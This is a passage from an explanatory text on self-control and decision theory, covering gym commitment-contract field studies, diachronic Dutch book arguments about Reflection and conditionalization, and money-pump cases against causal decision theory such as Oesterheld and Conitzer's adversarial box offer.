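But around 30% of members chose contracts to exercise less. That might make sense for someone who thinks she spends too much time at the gym, but not if she also wants to commit to going more. Yet nearly half of those who chose a contract for more visits also chose the matching one for fewer. If both choices had counted, someone who chose both would have received exactly $80 however often she went, when she could have had $160. That is a sure loss, much like buying bets on both the full box and the empty one for 1.2.

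Carrera and colleagues checked whether confusion or inattention could explain the choices. Members hadn't mistaken one kind of contract for the other, since those who expected to go frequently thought they were more likely to meet the higher target and less likely to stay under the limit. Very few failed the attention checks. The researchers concluded that many people judge unfamiliar contracts inaccurately, or tend to accept whatever they are offered. When few people want a contract, such errors increase the number who choose one. If 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of picking the wrong option, about 14% will choose one.

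They also measured self-knowledge without relying on contracts. They asked members to imagine being paid for each visit, then to say how often they would go and how much the offer was worth to them. If a member expects to make eight visits and has no problem with self-control, a small increase in the payment should be worth eight times that increase to her. If she values it more than that, she must also value the extra visits it will lead her to make. On average, members valued an extra visit by their future selves at $1.78, so they were somewhat aware of their self-control problem.

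Members were still much too optimistic. With no payment, they expected to make 11.5 visits in four weeks but made 7.2. Carrera and colleagues estimated an average $\beta$ of 0.55 and an average $\hat\beta$ of 0.84. By these estimates, members were aware of only about a third of their present bias.

Before the questions, some members had seen a graph of their past visits and learned that people at their gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. The improved version of this treatment made their forecasts more accurate and raised the value they placed on changing their behaviour. It also made them more doubtful that a contract for more visits would help them change, and less likely to sign one. Judged by their long-run preferences, people who took up the contract for 12 visits lost an average of $18.69. Carrera and colleagues found that paying everyone a small amount per visit would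 have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

These members weren't risking their own savings, and people are less willing to accept commitments when they have to put up their own money. The share of mistaken choices may therefore be lower among Philippine savers or smokers. But nobody asked those savers whether they would also like a contract to save less, so it isn't clear how many of them chose carefully.

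### Reading self-knowledge from a signature

Paying for a lock doesn't alone show that a person understands herself. She may be a sophisticated saver, or she may be right that she needs a lock but have bought one that is too weak. She may dislike temptation that she would resist anyway, or be hiding money from a relative. She may also have misjudged the offer. A refusal is no easier to interpret. She may refuse because she wrongly expects to behave well, because she has no self-control problem, or because she knows that her life is too uncertain for a lock.

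More recent field trials suggest that self-knowledge also varies with the setting. Carrera and colleagues cite a study by Bai and colleagues of patients with high blood pressure, who could pay in advance for visits to a doctor. The patients had an estimated $\beta$ of 0.37 and $\hat\beta$ of 0.80. Only about a third of those who paid attended even one visit, and Bai and colleagues concluded that such contracts probably harmed people. Allcott and colleagues estimated a $\beta$ of 0.74 and a $\hat\beta$ of 0.77 for payday-loan borrowers. These borrowers knew almost exactly how impatient they would be, perhaps because they had learned from earlier loans. Taking an expensive loan is therefore not enough to show that a person is naive, nor is paying for a commitment enough to show that she is sophisticated.

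The size and terms of a commitment are better evidence of whether someone thought it through than the fact that she accepted it. Someone who chooses the smallest fine on offer after years of failing to save has probably misjudged herself, while someone who accepts a large fine but sets a modest target has probably thought about what she will actually do.

People's choices after some experience are better evidence still. The data-entry workers who showed signs of present bias were more likely to choose the demanding contracts, but only after they had worked under such contracts for a while. Two thirds of the savers who completed John's binding plan asked for another and chose a new fine for themselves. They had already seen how the first fine affected them, so their second choice depended much less on guessing how patient they would be.

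## A bettor whose beliefs will be altered

The saver who paid for a lock expected her preferences to change. A bettor who always wants as much money as possible can also fear her later choices, because she expects to believe something false.

Suppose that on Thursday a bettor is 0.5 confident that it will rain on Saturday. She knows that on Friday she will take a drug that makes people 0.9 confident of rain, whatever the evidence. On Thursday she sells a dealer a bet that pays $1 if it rains, for $0.50. On Friday she buys the same bet back for $0.90. The two bets cancel out whether or not it rains, so she is certain to lose $0.40. Each price matches her confidence at the time, and the dealer could improve both by a cent to make sure she accepts.

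This is a Dutch book over time. The dealer knows no more about the weather than the bettor does, and she knows on Thursday what he will offer, so he stays within the usual limits on what an exploiter may know. He exploited her whether he supplied the drug or merely heard about her prescription, but he manipulated her only if he supplied it.

She might try to protect herself by refusing to sell on Thursday. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that Dutch books over time don't work, because the agent will foresee them and turn down the early bets. But refusing helps only if it would keep the dealer away on Friday. If he comes anyway, she will pay 0.90 for a bet that she thinks on Thursday is worth 0.50. By her Thursday beliefs, she loses 0.40 on average if she refuses to sell, and exactly 0.40 if she sells.

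She would do better to close her betting account before she takes the drug. If she leaves it open, the dealer will take 0.40 from her, so by her Thursday beliefs any smaller fee for closing it is worth paying. If she pays 0.10, she fails the time-consistency test, and she also fails the sure-loss test if "refuse every bet" counts as a plan she could have followed. But she won't refuse the bets once she has taken the drug, so losing 0.10 is the best result she can bring about.

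### Betting on a forecast

Philosophers first used Dutch books over time to defend a rule about learning. Conditionalization requires an agent who learns $E$ to adopt the confidence in $H$ that she previously had in $H$ given $E$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=P(H\mid E)$$

Suppose there is no drug, but on Friday the bettor will hear a forecast, which is equally likely to be wet or dry. On Thursday she is 0.7 confident of rain given a wet forecast and 0.3 given a dry one. A wet forecast should therefore raise her confidence from 0.5 to 0.7, but suppose it will raise it to 0.9 instead.

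David Lewis worked out how a dealer can profit from this. On Thursday the dealer pays the bettor 0.70 for a bet on rain, and they agree to cancel the deal if the forecast is dry. He also bets her 0.10, at even odds, that the forecast will be dry. She thinks both deals are fair. If the forecast is wet, he sells the rain bet back to her for 0.90, so she loses 0.20 on rain and wins 0.10 on the forecast. If it is dry, they cancel the rain bet and she loses 0.10 on the forecast, so she ends up 0.10 behind either way.

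A bettor who moves too little is also vulnerable. If she would move only to 0.6 after a wet forecast, the dealer reverses all the trades and makes a certain 0.05. In general, her loss on a 1-dollar bet is

$$P(E)\times\left|\,P_{\text{new}}(H)-P(H\mid E)\,\right|$$

Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that no dealer can construct a set of bets that guarantees a loss for someone who obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes on what she learns.

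### Trusting one's future self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a similar set of bets to defend a principle he called Reflection:

$$P(H\mid P_{\text{new}}(H)=r)=r$$

If an agent supposes that she will later have confidence $r$ in a claim, her current confidence in it, given that supposition, should also be $r$. Her overall confidence now should therefore equal the average of the confidence levels she might later have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, a bettor who thinks she is equally likely to move to 0.7 or 0.3 should now be at 0.5.

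Matching the average isn't enough to satisfy the principle. A bettor who will jump to 0.9 or 0.1 also expects to be at 0.5 on average. But if she knows that reaching 0.9 will mean only that she heard a forecast of rain, her current confidence in rain, conditional on reaching 0.9, should be 0.7.

The drug comes from a counterexample by David Christensen. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) describes a drug called LSQ that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. To obey Reflection, someone who is certain that she will take LSQ would already have to be 0.99 confident that she can fly. But taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly.

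Following the same advice, our bettor would already be 0.9 confident on Thursday that it will rain. She would sell the bet for 0.90 and buy it back for 0.90, so the dealer would gain nothing from those two trades. But on Thursday she would also pay anyone 0.90 for a bet that, on her evidence, is worth 0.50. She would avoid a sure loss by adopting the false belief a day before the drug causes it. An agent can therefore pass the sure-loss test by making her beliefs worse.

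Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that the critics' examples mainly resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw a period when he wouldn't be thinking properly. Van Fraassen defended Reflection without using Dutch books, by trying to derive it from conditionalization. Jonathan Weisberg replied that the derivation works only for an agent who is certain that she will conditionalize and that she will know her own degrees of confidence. A bettor who is about to take the drug isn't certain that she will conditionalize.

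Briggs keeps Reflection for agents who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence, and corrects it for everyone else:

$$P(H\mid P_{\text{new}}(H)=r)=r-D_r$$

Here $D_r$ is the amount by which the agent expects $r$ to exceed what her evidence will support. For the bettor it is 0.4, so her confidence stays at 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. In an example from Maher, a magician will tell you how a coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain he is right. You are now 90% sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. His report therefore has a 95% chance of being right, so $D_r$ is 0.05. Supposing that he will convince you the coin landed heads, you should now be 0.95 confident of heads.

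An expected change of mind can still be a reason to revise a belief now. Briggs considers a small-town scientist who believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that scientists like her usually come to doubt their discoveries, with good reason, within three months. If she expects sound evidence to make her doubt hers, she should already be less confident.

### Briggs's test for self-doubt

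If Reflection can give bad advice, something must be wrong with the Dutch book argument for it. Briggs blames a confusion between incoherent beliefs and doubt about one's own beliefs. Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it won't is incoherent, because her beliefs can't both be true. Briggs calls a person self-doubting if she believes that she holds both of these beliefs. She may be wrong about herself, or may have good evidence that she is muddled, but what she believes could be true.

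Briggs applies this distinction to betting by fixing the list of bets that an agent's actual beliefs lead her to accept. Briggs then considers what those same bets would pay in every possible situation, including situations in which the agent would have had other beliefs and made other bets. Her beliefs are incoherent if the bets lose money in every situation, but the Dutch book reveals only self-doubt if they make money in some.

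Suppose the bettor thinks there is an even chance that someone will put the drug in her coffee. On Thursday the dealer pays her 0.50 for a bet on rain, which they will cancel if she stays sober. He also bets her 0.20, at even odds, that she will stay sober. If she gets the drug, he sells the rain bet back to her for 0.90, so she loses 0.40 on that bet but wins 0.20 on the side bet. If she stays sober, she loses 0.20 on the side bet. Either way, she loses 0.20 overall.

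If she stays sober, her list contains only Thursday's two bets. If she had taken the drug, those bets would have made her 0.20 from the side bet and another 0.50 if Saturday was dry. Since the list could have made 0.70, the test detects only self-doubt. That seems right, because she only suspected that someone might drug her.

The bettor who would jump to 0.9 after a wet forecast, by contrast, is incoherent by this test. If the forecast is wet, all three bets are on the list and she loses 0.10. If it is dry, she loses 0.10 on Thursday's bets, and Briggs doesn't let us suppose that it was wet. This is because Briggs assumes that an agent can't be mistaken about her evidence, and counts only situations in which that evidence is true. The two verdicts differ largely because the test lets us vary whether a bettor took the drug but not what the forecast was.

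### When the bettor knows her own mind

Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, uses this feature of the test to argue against it. Suppose that on Friday the bettor will know how confident she is, perhaps because someone will offer her a bet and she will notice how she responds. Her level of confidence is then part of her evidence. If she is sober, we can no longer suppose under the test that she took the drug, so her bets lose 0.20 in every situation that counts, and she is incoherent by the test's standard. But the only change is that she will know how confident she is, which could hardly make a coherent person incoherent.

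Mahtani reports that Briggs accepted this consequence. On Briggs's view, such a person isn't a true conditionalizer, because for all she knows she might fail to conditionalize, and conditionalizing by luck isn't enough. Mahtani answers with the example of a spectator at a chess game who learns from a master that one player can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator quickly works through the moves and correctly concludes which player it is, but isn't certain that she has made no mistake. It would be unreasonable to call her incoherent for that. Mahtani concludes that the test fails, and that without it the Dutch book arguments for conditionalization and Reflection either both succeed or both fail.

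Mahtani also points out that Briggs must call someone incoherent if she is certain that she will fail to conditionalize. Our original bettor is certain to take the drug. Her list contains a sale at 0.50 and a purchase at 0.90, which together lose 0.40 in every situation, so she fails the test. This verdict is less harsh than it sounds, because her Thursday beliefs are coherent on their own and conflict only with the ones the drug will give her on Friday. Briggs allows that incoherence over time may be unavoidable, or even worth choosing if the drug's benefits are large enough, and that someone in that position is right to expect it.

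### If the dealer can misread the bettor

Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, has a simpler objection to the Dutch book for Reflection. The dealer must know on Friday whether the bettor is 0.9 confident. If she has taken the drug but he thinks she is sober, he won't sell the bet back to her, and she ends up 0.70 ahead if Saturday is dry. Briggs's test gives the same gain, but Rescorla treats it as a real possibility. The bettor's loss isn't sure, because it depends on nobody misjudging her confidence, and people misjudge each other's confidence and even their own.

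Rescorla shows that the dealer can still exploit the bettor whose confidence in rain rises too far after a wet forecast, even if they might both mishear the forecast. On Friday he offers to sell her back the rain bet for 0.90 whichever forecast they think they heard, with a clause that cancels the sale if the actual forecast was dry. A bettor who is certain she heard a dry forecast expects the clause to apply, so she has no objection. She still loses 0.10 in every case.

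Rescorla extends Skyrms's theorem to such mistakes and proves that a bettor who conditionalizes is safe in these settings even if she violates Reflection. This identifies the source of the problem better than Briggs's test does. Merely fearing the drug doesn't expose a bettor to a sure loss. If she takes it, she won't conditionalize on Friday, and the dealer profits from that failure, not from her prediction of it.

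Mahtani rejects the Dutch book for Reflection on other grounds in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*. As Rescorla describes the argument, a genuine Dutch book should still produce a loss if we reinterpret the non-logical words in the bets, and the book for Reflection doesn't. Rescorla replies that people bet on what a sentence means, so changing its meaning changes the bet. In *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), van Fraassen comments that Rescorla uses a weakened concept of sure loss, while Rescorla thinks the original concept left out outcomes that could easily occur.

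### Whether anyone made a bad decision

These replies leave the bettor who is certain she will take the drug, and does, with a loss of 0.40. Christensen thought such a loss needn't count against her, because her beliefs on different days don't have to agree any more than two people's do. Briggs finds this too permissive, since nobody could plan or draw inferences if their earlier and later beliefs fitted together no better than those of two strangers.

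Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, goes further than Christensen and denies that a predictable loss over time is enough to show that an agent's beliefs or preferences are irrational. Hedden's argument depends on what counts as an option. Suppose a hiker could wade across a raging creek but seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden infers that something is an option for an agent only if she can do it and believes that she can. Hedden then argues that only the decisions she can make at that moment always meet this standard.

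On Thursday, then, the bettor can decide whether to sell, but not whether to buy on Friday, since she will make that decision under the drug. She never had the option "sell on Thursday and buy on Friday", so she can't have been irrational to choose it. Both selling at 0.50 on Thursday and buying at 0.90 on Friday are reasonable by her beliefs at the time. This reasoning underlies Hedden's comparison with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a comparison that Gustafsson rejected for the trader with cyclic preferences.

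Like that trader, the bettor wants the same thing throughout. But on Friday her beliefs about the weather will differ from her earlier ones, and the drug stops her from passing on her better judgment. Hedden's excuse is therefore more convincing for her than for the trader.

The excuse is also limited, because Hedden says that a rational agent who can bind herself, and knows it, will avoid the loss. Closing the account is a single decision the bettor can make on Thursday. If she could close it for 0.10 and leaves it open, she has made a bad choice by the beliefs she holds at that moment, and Hedden can criticise her for it. If she couldn't close it, she has been unlucky. The dealer makes 0.40 either way, so his profit doesn't show whether she made a mistake.

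### Why overreacting costs more than underreacting

Lewis's dealer bets both before and after the forecast, hears it himself, and knows how the bettor will misread it. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, work out what a weaker dealer could do. This dealer and the bettor start with the same beliefs, and then she alone hears the forecast. He knows how likely each forecast is and how she would react to it, but not which one she heard. He then makes a single offer, which may be a menu of bets, and she can pick one or refuse them all.

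In their terms, an agent overreacts to news if the correct new belief lies between her old belief and her new one. She underreacts if her new belief lies between her old belief and the correct one. They prove that if she overreacts to even one possible forecast, the dealer can make her average loss as large as he likes. If she underreacts to every forecast, no menu can give her an average loss.

Suppose the dealer offers a bet that pays the bettor 1 if it rains and costs her 4 if it doesn't. She should accept only if she is at least 0.8 confident of rain. After a wet forecast, her confidence should be 0.7, which makes the bet worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. If it has jumped to 0.9 instead, she values the bet at 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and accepts. Half the forecasts are wet, and she refuses the bet after a dry one, so her expected loss is 0.25 overall. The table compares this dealer with Lewis's, who trades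 1-dollar bets on rain.

| Confidence after a wet forecast | Value she puts on the bet | Average result with the weaker dealer | Certain result with Lewis's dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (correct) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.05 |

If the dealer multiplies the stakes by 1,000, the bettor at 0.9 still accepts and loses 250 on average. Her average loss has no upper limit in theory because multiplying the stakes doesn't change whether the bet looks good to her. This isn't a sure loss, though, since she wins whenever she accepts and it rains.

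The bettor who underreacts also makes mistakes, but this dealer can't profit from them. Suppose that after a dry forecast she moves to 0.4 when she should move to 0.3. The dealer offers a bet that wins her 0.65 if it rains and loses her 0.35 if it doesn't. She accepts, although the bet's expected value to her is −0.05. But she would also accept it after a wet forecast, when its expected value is 0.35. Since the dealer can't tell which forecast she heard, the offer gains her 0.15 on average. Her beliefs stay too close to where they started, so any single bet she wrongly accepts would also have looked good before the forecast, and her gains from it after other forecasts make up for the loss. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that the dealer can't profit from her by offering a menu of bets either.

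That protection depends on the forecast being private. If the dealer could hear it, he would offer the same bet only after dry forecasts and gain 0.05 each time. The result also depends on the two starting with the same beliefs. Otherwise, the dealer may think the bettor is overreacting when she has reasoned well from her own starting beliefs. He would then expect to profit from her, but he might be the one who is wrong.

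The theorem about overreaction also has a technical condition. When the only outcomes are rain and no rain, it covers only cases with two possible forecasts. If a third, much stronger forecast were possible, the bettor could overreact to a mild one and still be no more confident than the strong one would have justified, so the proof wouldn't apply to her.

A bettor can also be vulnerable even if she is never more confident than some forecast would justify. Suppose she misreads one in five dry forecasts as wet, as people do when they take contrary evidence as confirming what they expected. The dealer offers a bet that wins 0.30 if it rains and loses 0.70 if it doesn't. After a real wet forecast, this bet is fair. After a dry forecast that she has misread, she still thinks the bet is fair, but it is worth −0.40. This happens one time in ten overall, so she loses 0.04 on average.

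These results also change what the bettor on the drug should pay to close her account. The figure of 0.40 assumed that the dealer would sell her a single 1-dollar bet on Friday. If he can choose the terms, he can offer her the bet that gains her 1 if she wins and loses her 4 if she doesn't. She will accept it at 0.9, although it is worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 by her Thursday beliefs. He can also raise the stakes, so her Thursday self should be willing to pay far more to close the account. If the drug instead made her ignore the forecast and stay at 0.5, she would not lose money on average from any offer this dealer could make. She might miss some good bets, but would have no reason to pay to close the account.

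Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that this safety helps explain why people so often underreact. They cite a review by Daniel Benjamin that found people mostly underreact when they know the relevant probabilities. The theorems show an advantage of underreacting, but not that people underreact because of it. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer also cite surveys in which professional forecasters, households and investors overreact to news. This overreaction fits their explanation poorly, because investors have more reason than most people to expect someone to bet against their mistakes.

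## A buyer who pays to avoid a predictor's offer

The bettor wanted to close her account because a drug would distort her beliefs. A buyer may want the same kind of protection even when nothing will change his preferences or damage his judgment. He knows that someone has tried to predict his choice and that he will choose in a way that loses money on average.

Whether he is making a mistake depends on how an agent should choose when its choice is evidence about a prediction. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

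| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act using the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent should take only the opaque box. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would cause. The agent can't change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the chance that the opaque box holds the million.

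People who take one box usually end up much richer. Defenders of the causal theory reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* adds that these defenders can still recommend becoming the kind of person who takes one box before the prediction is made. This resembles Parfit's view that it can be rational to make yourself irrational.

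Newcomb's problem doesn't show that a causal decision theorist will waste money. He expects the opaque box to be empty, so he wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play, and he leaves with the best result he could have caused. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, therefore looked for a case in which he hands over money even though he could have kept all of it by walking away.

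### Two boxes at a dollar each

In the example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she thought he wouldn't buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about his average winnings and can't randomize his choice in a way she can't predict.

| Her prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
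|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

At least one box always has money in it, and this is what tempts a causal decision theorist. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities he gives to the three predictions before he takes his own choice into account. Box 1 is full with probability $p_0+p_2$ and box 2 with probability $p_0+p_1$. Together these come to

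$$(p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1)=1+p_0\ge 1$$

so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 to him, and buying nothing is worth $0. He buys.

But whichever box he buys, there is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. He gains $2 one time in four and loses $1 three times in four, so he loses $0.25 on average, and the seller gains the same amount. An evidential buyer uses these figures from the start and declines.

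The causal buyer knows all the rules and can predict that he will regret his purchase. Once he has chosen a box, he treats his choice as evidence about the box's contents, and he agrees with the seller that the box he bought for $1 is worth only $0.75.

### Paying to have the offer withdrawn

This buyer sometimes wins, so he passes the sure-loss test. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a version in which he always loses. Offering to undo his purchase afterward for a small fee might not work, even though he will regret buying. If he knows about this second offer in advance, he can foresee that he will pay the fee and end up with nothing, so he may never buy a box.

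In this version, the extra offer comes first. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict what he will do on Monday, and he can't bind himself to a choice for Tuesday.

On Monday, the buyer can forecast his choice on Tuesday. He expects to buy a box and thinks it will be full with probability 0.25, so leaving the offer open is worth −$0.25 to him. Avoiding the offer costs $0.20, so he pays. He has lost $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

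The buyer learns nothing about the boxes between Monday and Tuesday. His calculations disagree because the causal theory treats a choice differently once the agent is making it. On Monday, he counts his likely purchase as evidence about the seller's prediction. On Tuesday, he leaves that evidence out when he compares his options, so buying seems to be worth at least $0.50.

The problem is what the buyer will do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who followed the evidential theory on Monday, but knew he would follow the causal theory on Tuesday, would also pay. The seller should hope that he refuses, because she would then make $0.25 on average instead of $0.20. So Monday's offer replaces a possible loss with a certain one, but both parties expect it to leave the buyer better off.

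### How this differs from destroying a key

Both the buyer and the guard who destroyed her key paid to lose an option, so both fail the time-consistency test. The guard's payment changed what the robber did, but the buyer's payment doesn't change what the seller put in the boxes on Sunday. The seller can take money from him on Tuesday only if he chooses to buy, so he is paying only to prevent his own choice.

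In that respect the buyer is closer to the saver who bought a lock, but her preferences were going to change, while he wants as much money as possible on both days. The trader with cyclic preferences also paid to be left alone, and her preferences stayed the same throughout, but no consistent ranking could describe them. The buyer ranks outcomes consistently, but the rule he uses to choose between acts gets him into trouble.

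Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a variant in which the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account, hold the same beliefs and follow the same theory. She pays the $0.20, which is hard to criticise because she can't control what her husband does on Tuesday. Like the guard, she is protecting herself from someone else's choice. The buyer has the same reason to pay only if he must treat his Tuesday self as another person.

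He fails the sure-loss test if "refuse both offers" was a plan he could have followed. The drugged bettor could say that her Friday self could not have followed such a plan. The buyer will be sober on Tuesday and free to say no, so it is harder for him to deny that the plan was available. He also fails on ex ante optimality. As of Saturday, before the seller predicts anything, refusing both offers is worth $0, paying is worth −$0.20, and buying a box is worth −$0.25.

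### Whether the seller has an unfair advantage

The seller knows what she put in the boxes, so she is better informed than the buyer, like the man who peeked into the sealed box before making an offer. Gustafsson's limit on better-informed exploiters would therefore exclude the case. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and give them to the seller, who never looks inside. She then knows no more about their contents than the buyer does, and the calculations stay the same.

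A defender of the causal theory could instead deny that anyone can predict him well enough. But very little accuracy is enough, because a seller who guesses between the two boxes at random will be right about half the time. If she is right with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, she can still make a profit by replacing the $3 with any amount between

$$2\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

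dollars. For example, a seller who is right 55% of the time could use $2.10. The causal buyer would value one of the boxes at $0.05 or more after paying for it, and she would gain about $0.055 on average.

People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer who is a deterministic computer program is worse off, because a seller with his source code can predict him perfectly.

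He could protect himself by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. He would then pick the full box at least half the time and make $0.50 or more on average. But the causal theory never gives him a positive reason to toss the coin, because tossing it can't do better than picking the box he already thinks is more likely to be full. The seller can also discourage coin-tossing by emptying both boxes if she sees him do it. Tossing the coin would then cost him about $1, so he goes back to choosing without it.

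Whether such cases are possible is still disputed. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests investigating whether the adversarial offer, and other problems that seem difficult for the causal theory, could be realised. A proof that they couldn't would be the theory's best possible defence, but it would have to explain why a seller can't read a simple program's code.

### Deliberating until the beliefs settle

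So far the buyer has used the beliefs he held before he began to deliberate. Many causal decision theorists think he should keep updating them as he deliberates. As he leans toward box 1, he gains evidence that the seller predicted box 1, so box 2 starts to look better. If he then leans toward box 2, box 1 looks better again. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) describes this as a repeated calculation. The agent works out which option looks best, becomes more confident of choosing it, revises his beliefs about the prediction, and starts again until nothing changes.

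Deliberating in this way doesn't make the buyer decline. If he leans toward buying nothing, he has evidence that the seller foresaw this and filled both boxes, which makes buying more attractive. Solomon finds the same pattern in the Frustrater, a case by the philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent chooses either an envelope with $40 or one of two boxes that together hold $100, and a predictor has put the $100 where she thinks the agent won't look. As the agent deliberates, its confidence that it will take the envelope falls to zero.

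The buyer ends up evenly divided between the two boxes. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that this is enough to answer the case. He thinks the buyer should stay undecided, and that if the seller can't predict how the indecision will end, the buyer has an even chance of picking the full box. The buyer then expects to make $0.50 on Tuesday, so he refuses to pay on Monday and does better than an evidential buyer, who makes nothing.

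But if the seller can foresee the outcome, the buyer has no stable choice. Once he is sure he will buy box 1, he thinks box 2 is full with probability at least 0.75, so buying it is worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25. If he is sure he will decline, he expects at least that much from buying either box. Schwarz says that declining still seems better than buying, and that if the buyer somehow knows he will foolishly buy a box, paying $0.20 to prevent it is reasonable. On this view, buying is never rational under the causal theory, so the theory doesn't endorse a set of choices that adds up to a sure loss.

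That is a good reply to the claim that every version of the causal theory requires the loss. It is less useful to a predictable buyer, who still needs to know what to do on Tuesday. If the theory has no answer for him, his reason for declining has to come from outside the theory.

One possible reason is aversion to risk, which Solomon uses to show how a causal decision theorist could take the envelope in the Frustrater. Solomon relies on the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets an agent value an option by starting from its worst outcome and giving less than full weight to the chance of anything better. Suppose the buyer of the two boxes follows this theory and squares that chance. A box that is full with probability 0.5 is then worth −$1 + $3 × 0.25 = −$0.25 to him, so he declines.

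But the more confident he is of declining, the more likely it seems that both boxes are full. At a probability of 0.75, buying is worth about $0.69 even to this cautious buyer. In Solomon's version of the Frustrater, with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, an agent with the same attitude to risk ends up about 85% confident of taking the envelope. The same method helps much less here, because the buyer ends up only about 5% confident of declining if the seller's mistakes fall evenly on the other two options.

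Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves suggest that the buyer might consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Both boxes then look bad, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more on any set of probabilities. Borchert (2023) similarly appeals to imprecise beliefs to defend the causal theory in the Frustrater case, and thinks the defence also covers the adversarial offer.

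This is the most promising repair, because it protects a predictable buyer and keeps the principle that led causal decision theorists to take both boxes. But it requires giving up another attractive principle. The buyer knows that at least one of the boxes is full, and many philosophers think a rational agent offered two such complementary bets at these prices should accept one.

### A loss spread over two days

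Another defence is that the buyer does pay on Monday, but that this doesn't count against the theory. Like Hedden's excuse for the drugged bettor, this defence relies on judging each choice separately, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a common view. Paying on Monday is the buyer's best choice given what he will do on Tuesday, so it isn't a mistake.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that agents can sometimes have good reason to disagree with their later selves. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines him, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put in the million. Without a commitment, he takes both boxes after the examination. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist would likewise pay to commit to taking one box before seeing what is inside, but would take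 both after seeing it.

In each of these cases, an event between the two choices explains the change. The causal agent loses his influence over the prediction, and the evidential agent learns what is in the boxes. Nothing like this happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. Even if losses over time never counted against a theory, the buyer still loses $0.25 on average in the original offer, which involves only one choice.

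The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues from the causal theory's own reasoning. The simplest case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that you shouldn't do something if you know it will leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, explains his view that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. The buyer who pays on Monday knows that he will be $0.20 worse off than if he had refused both offers. A causal decision theorist can answer that a single act is enough to take both of Newcomb's boxes but not to refuse both offers. This is a real difference, but it seems a weak excuse for someone who could easily refuse each offer when it came.

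The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes a harder case where staying undecided doesn't help. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she thinks the agent will end up with, $100 in the next box and a debt of $100 in the remaining one.

Suppose the agent takes A. If it expects to keep A, it thinks A holds $0 and B holds $100, so swapping would leave it with $40 instead of nothing. If it expects to swap, it thinks A holds the $100 debt and B holds $0, so swapping would cost it $60 and keeping A would cost it $100. Either way, swapping looks $40 better, and the same is true if it starts with B or C. A causal decision theorist therefore swaps and loses $60, while an evidential one keeps its box and breaks even. If the predictor never makes mistakes, the $60 loss is certain.

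Schwarz reports that Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to people who each act sensibly but together ruin a shared resource. Schwarz thinks this can't be right, since such tragedies don't arise among people who all care only about the same total. Gustafsson made much the same objection to Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Schwarz prefers the old reply to Newcomb's problem, that the set-up favours evidential agents. If predicted to take A first, an evidential agent will find nothing in it, while a causal agent will find a debt of $100.

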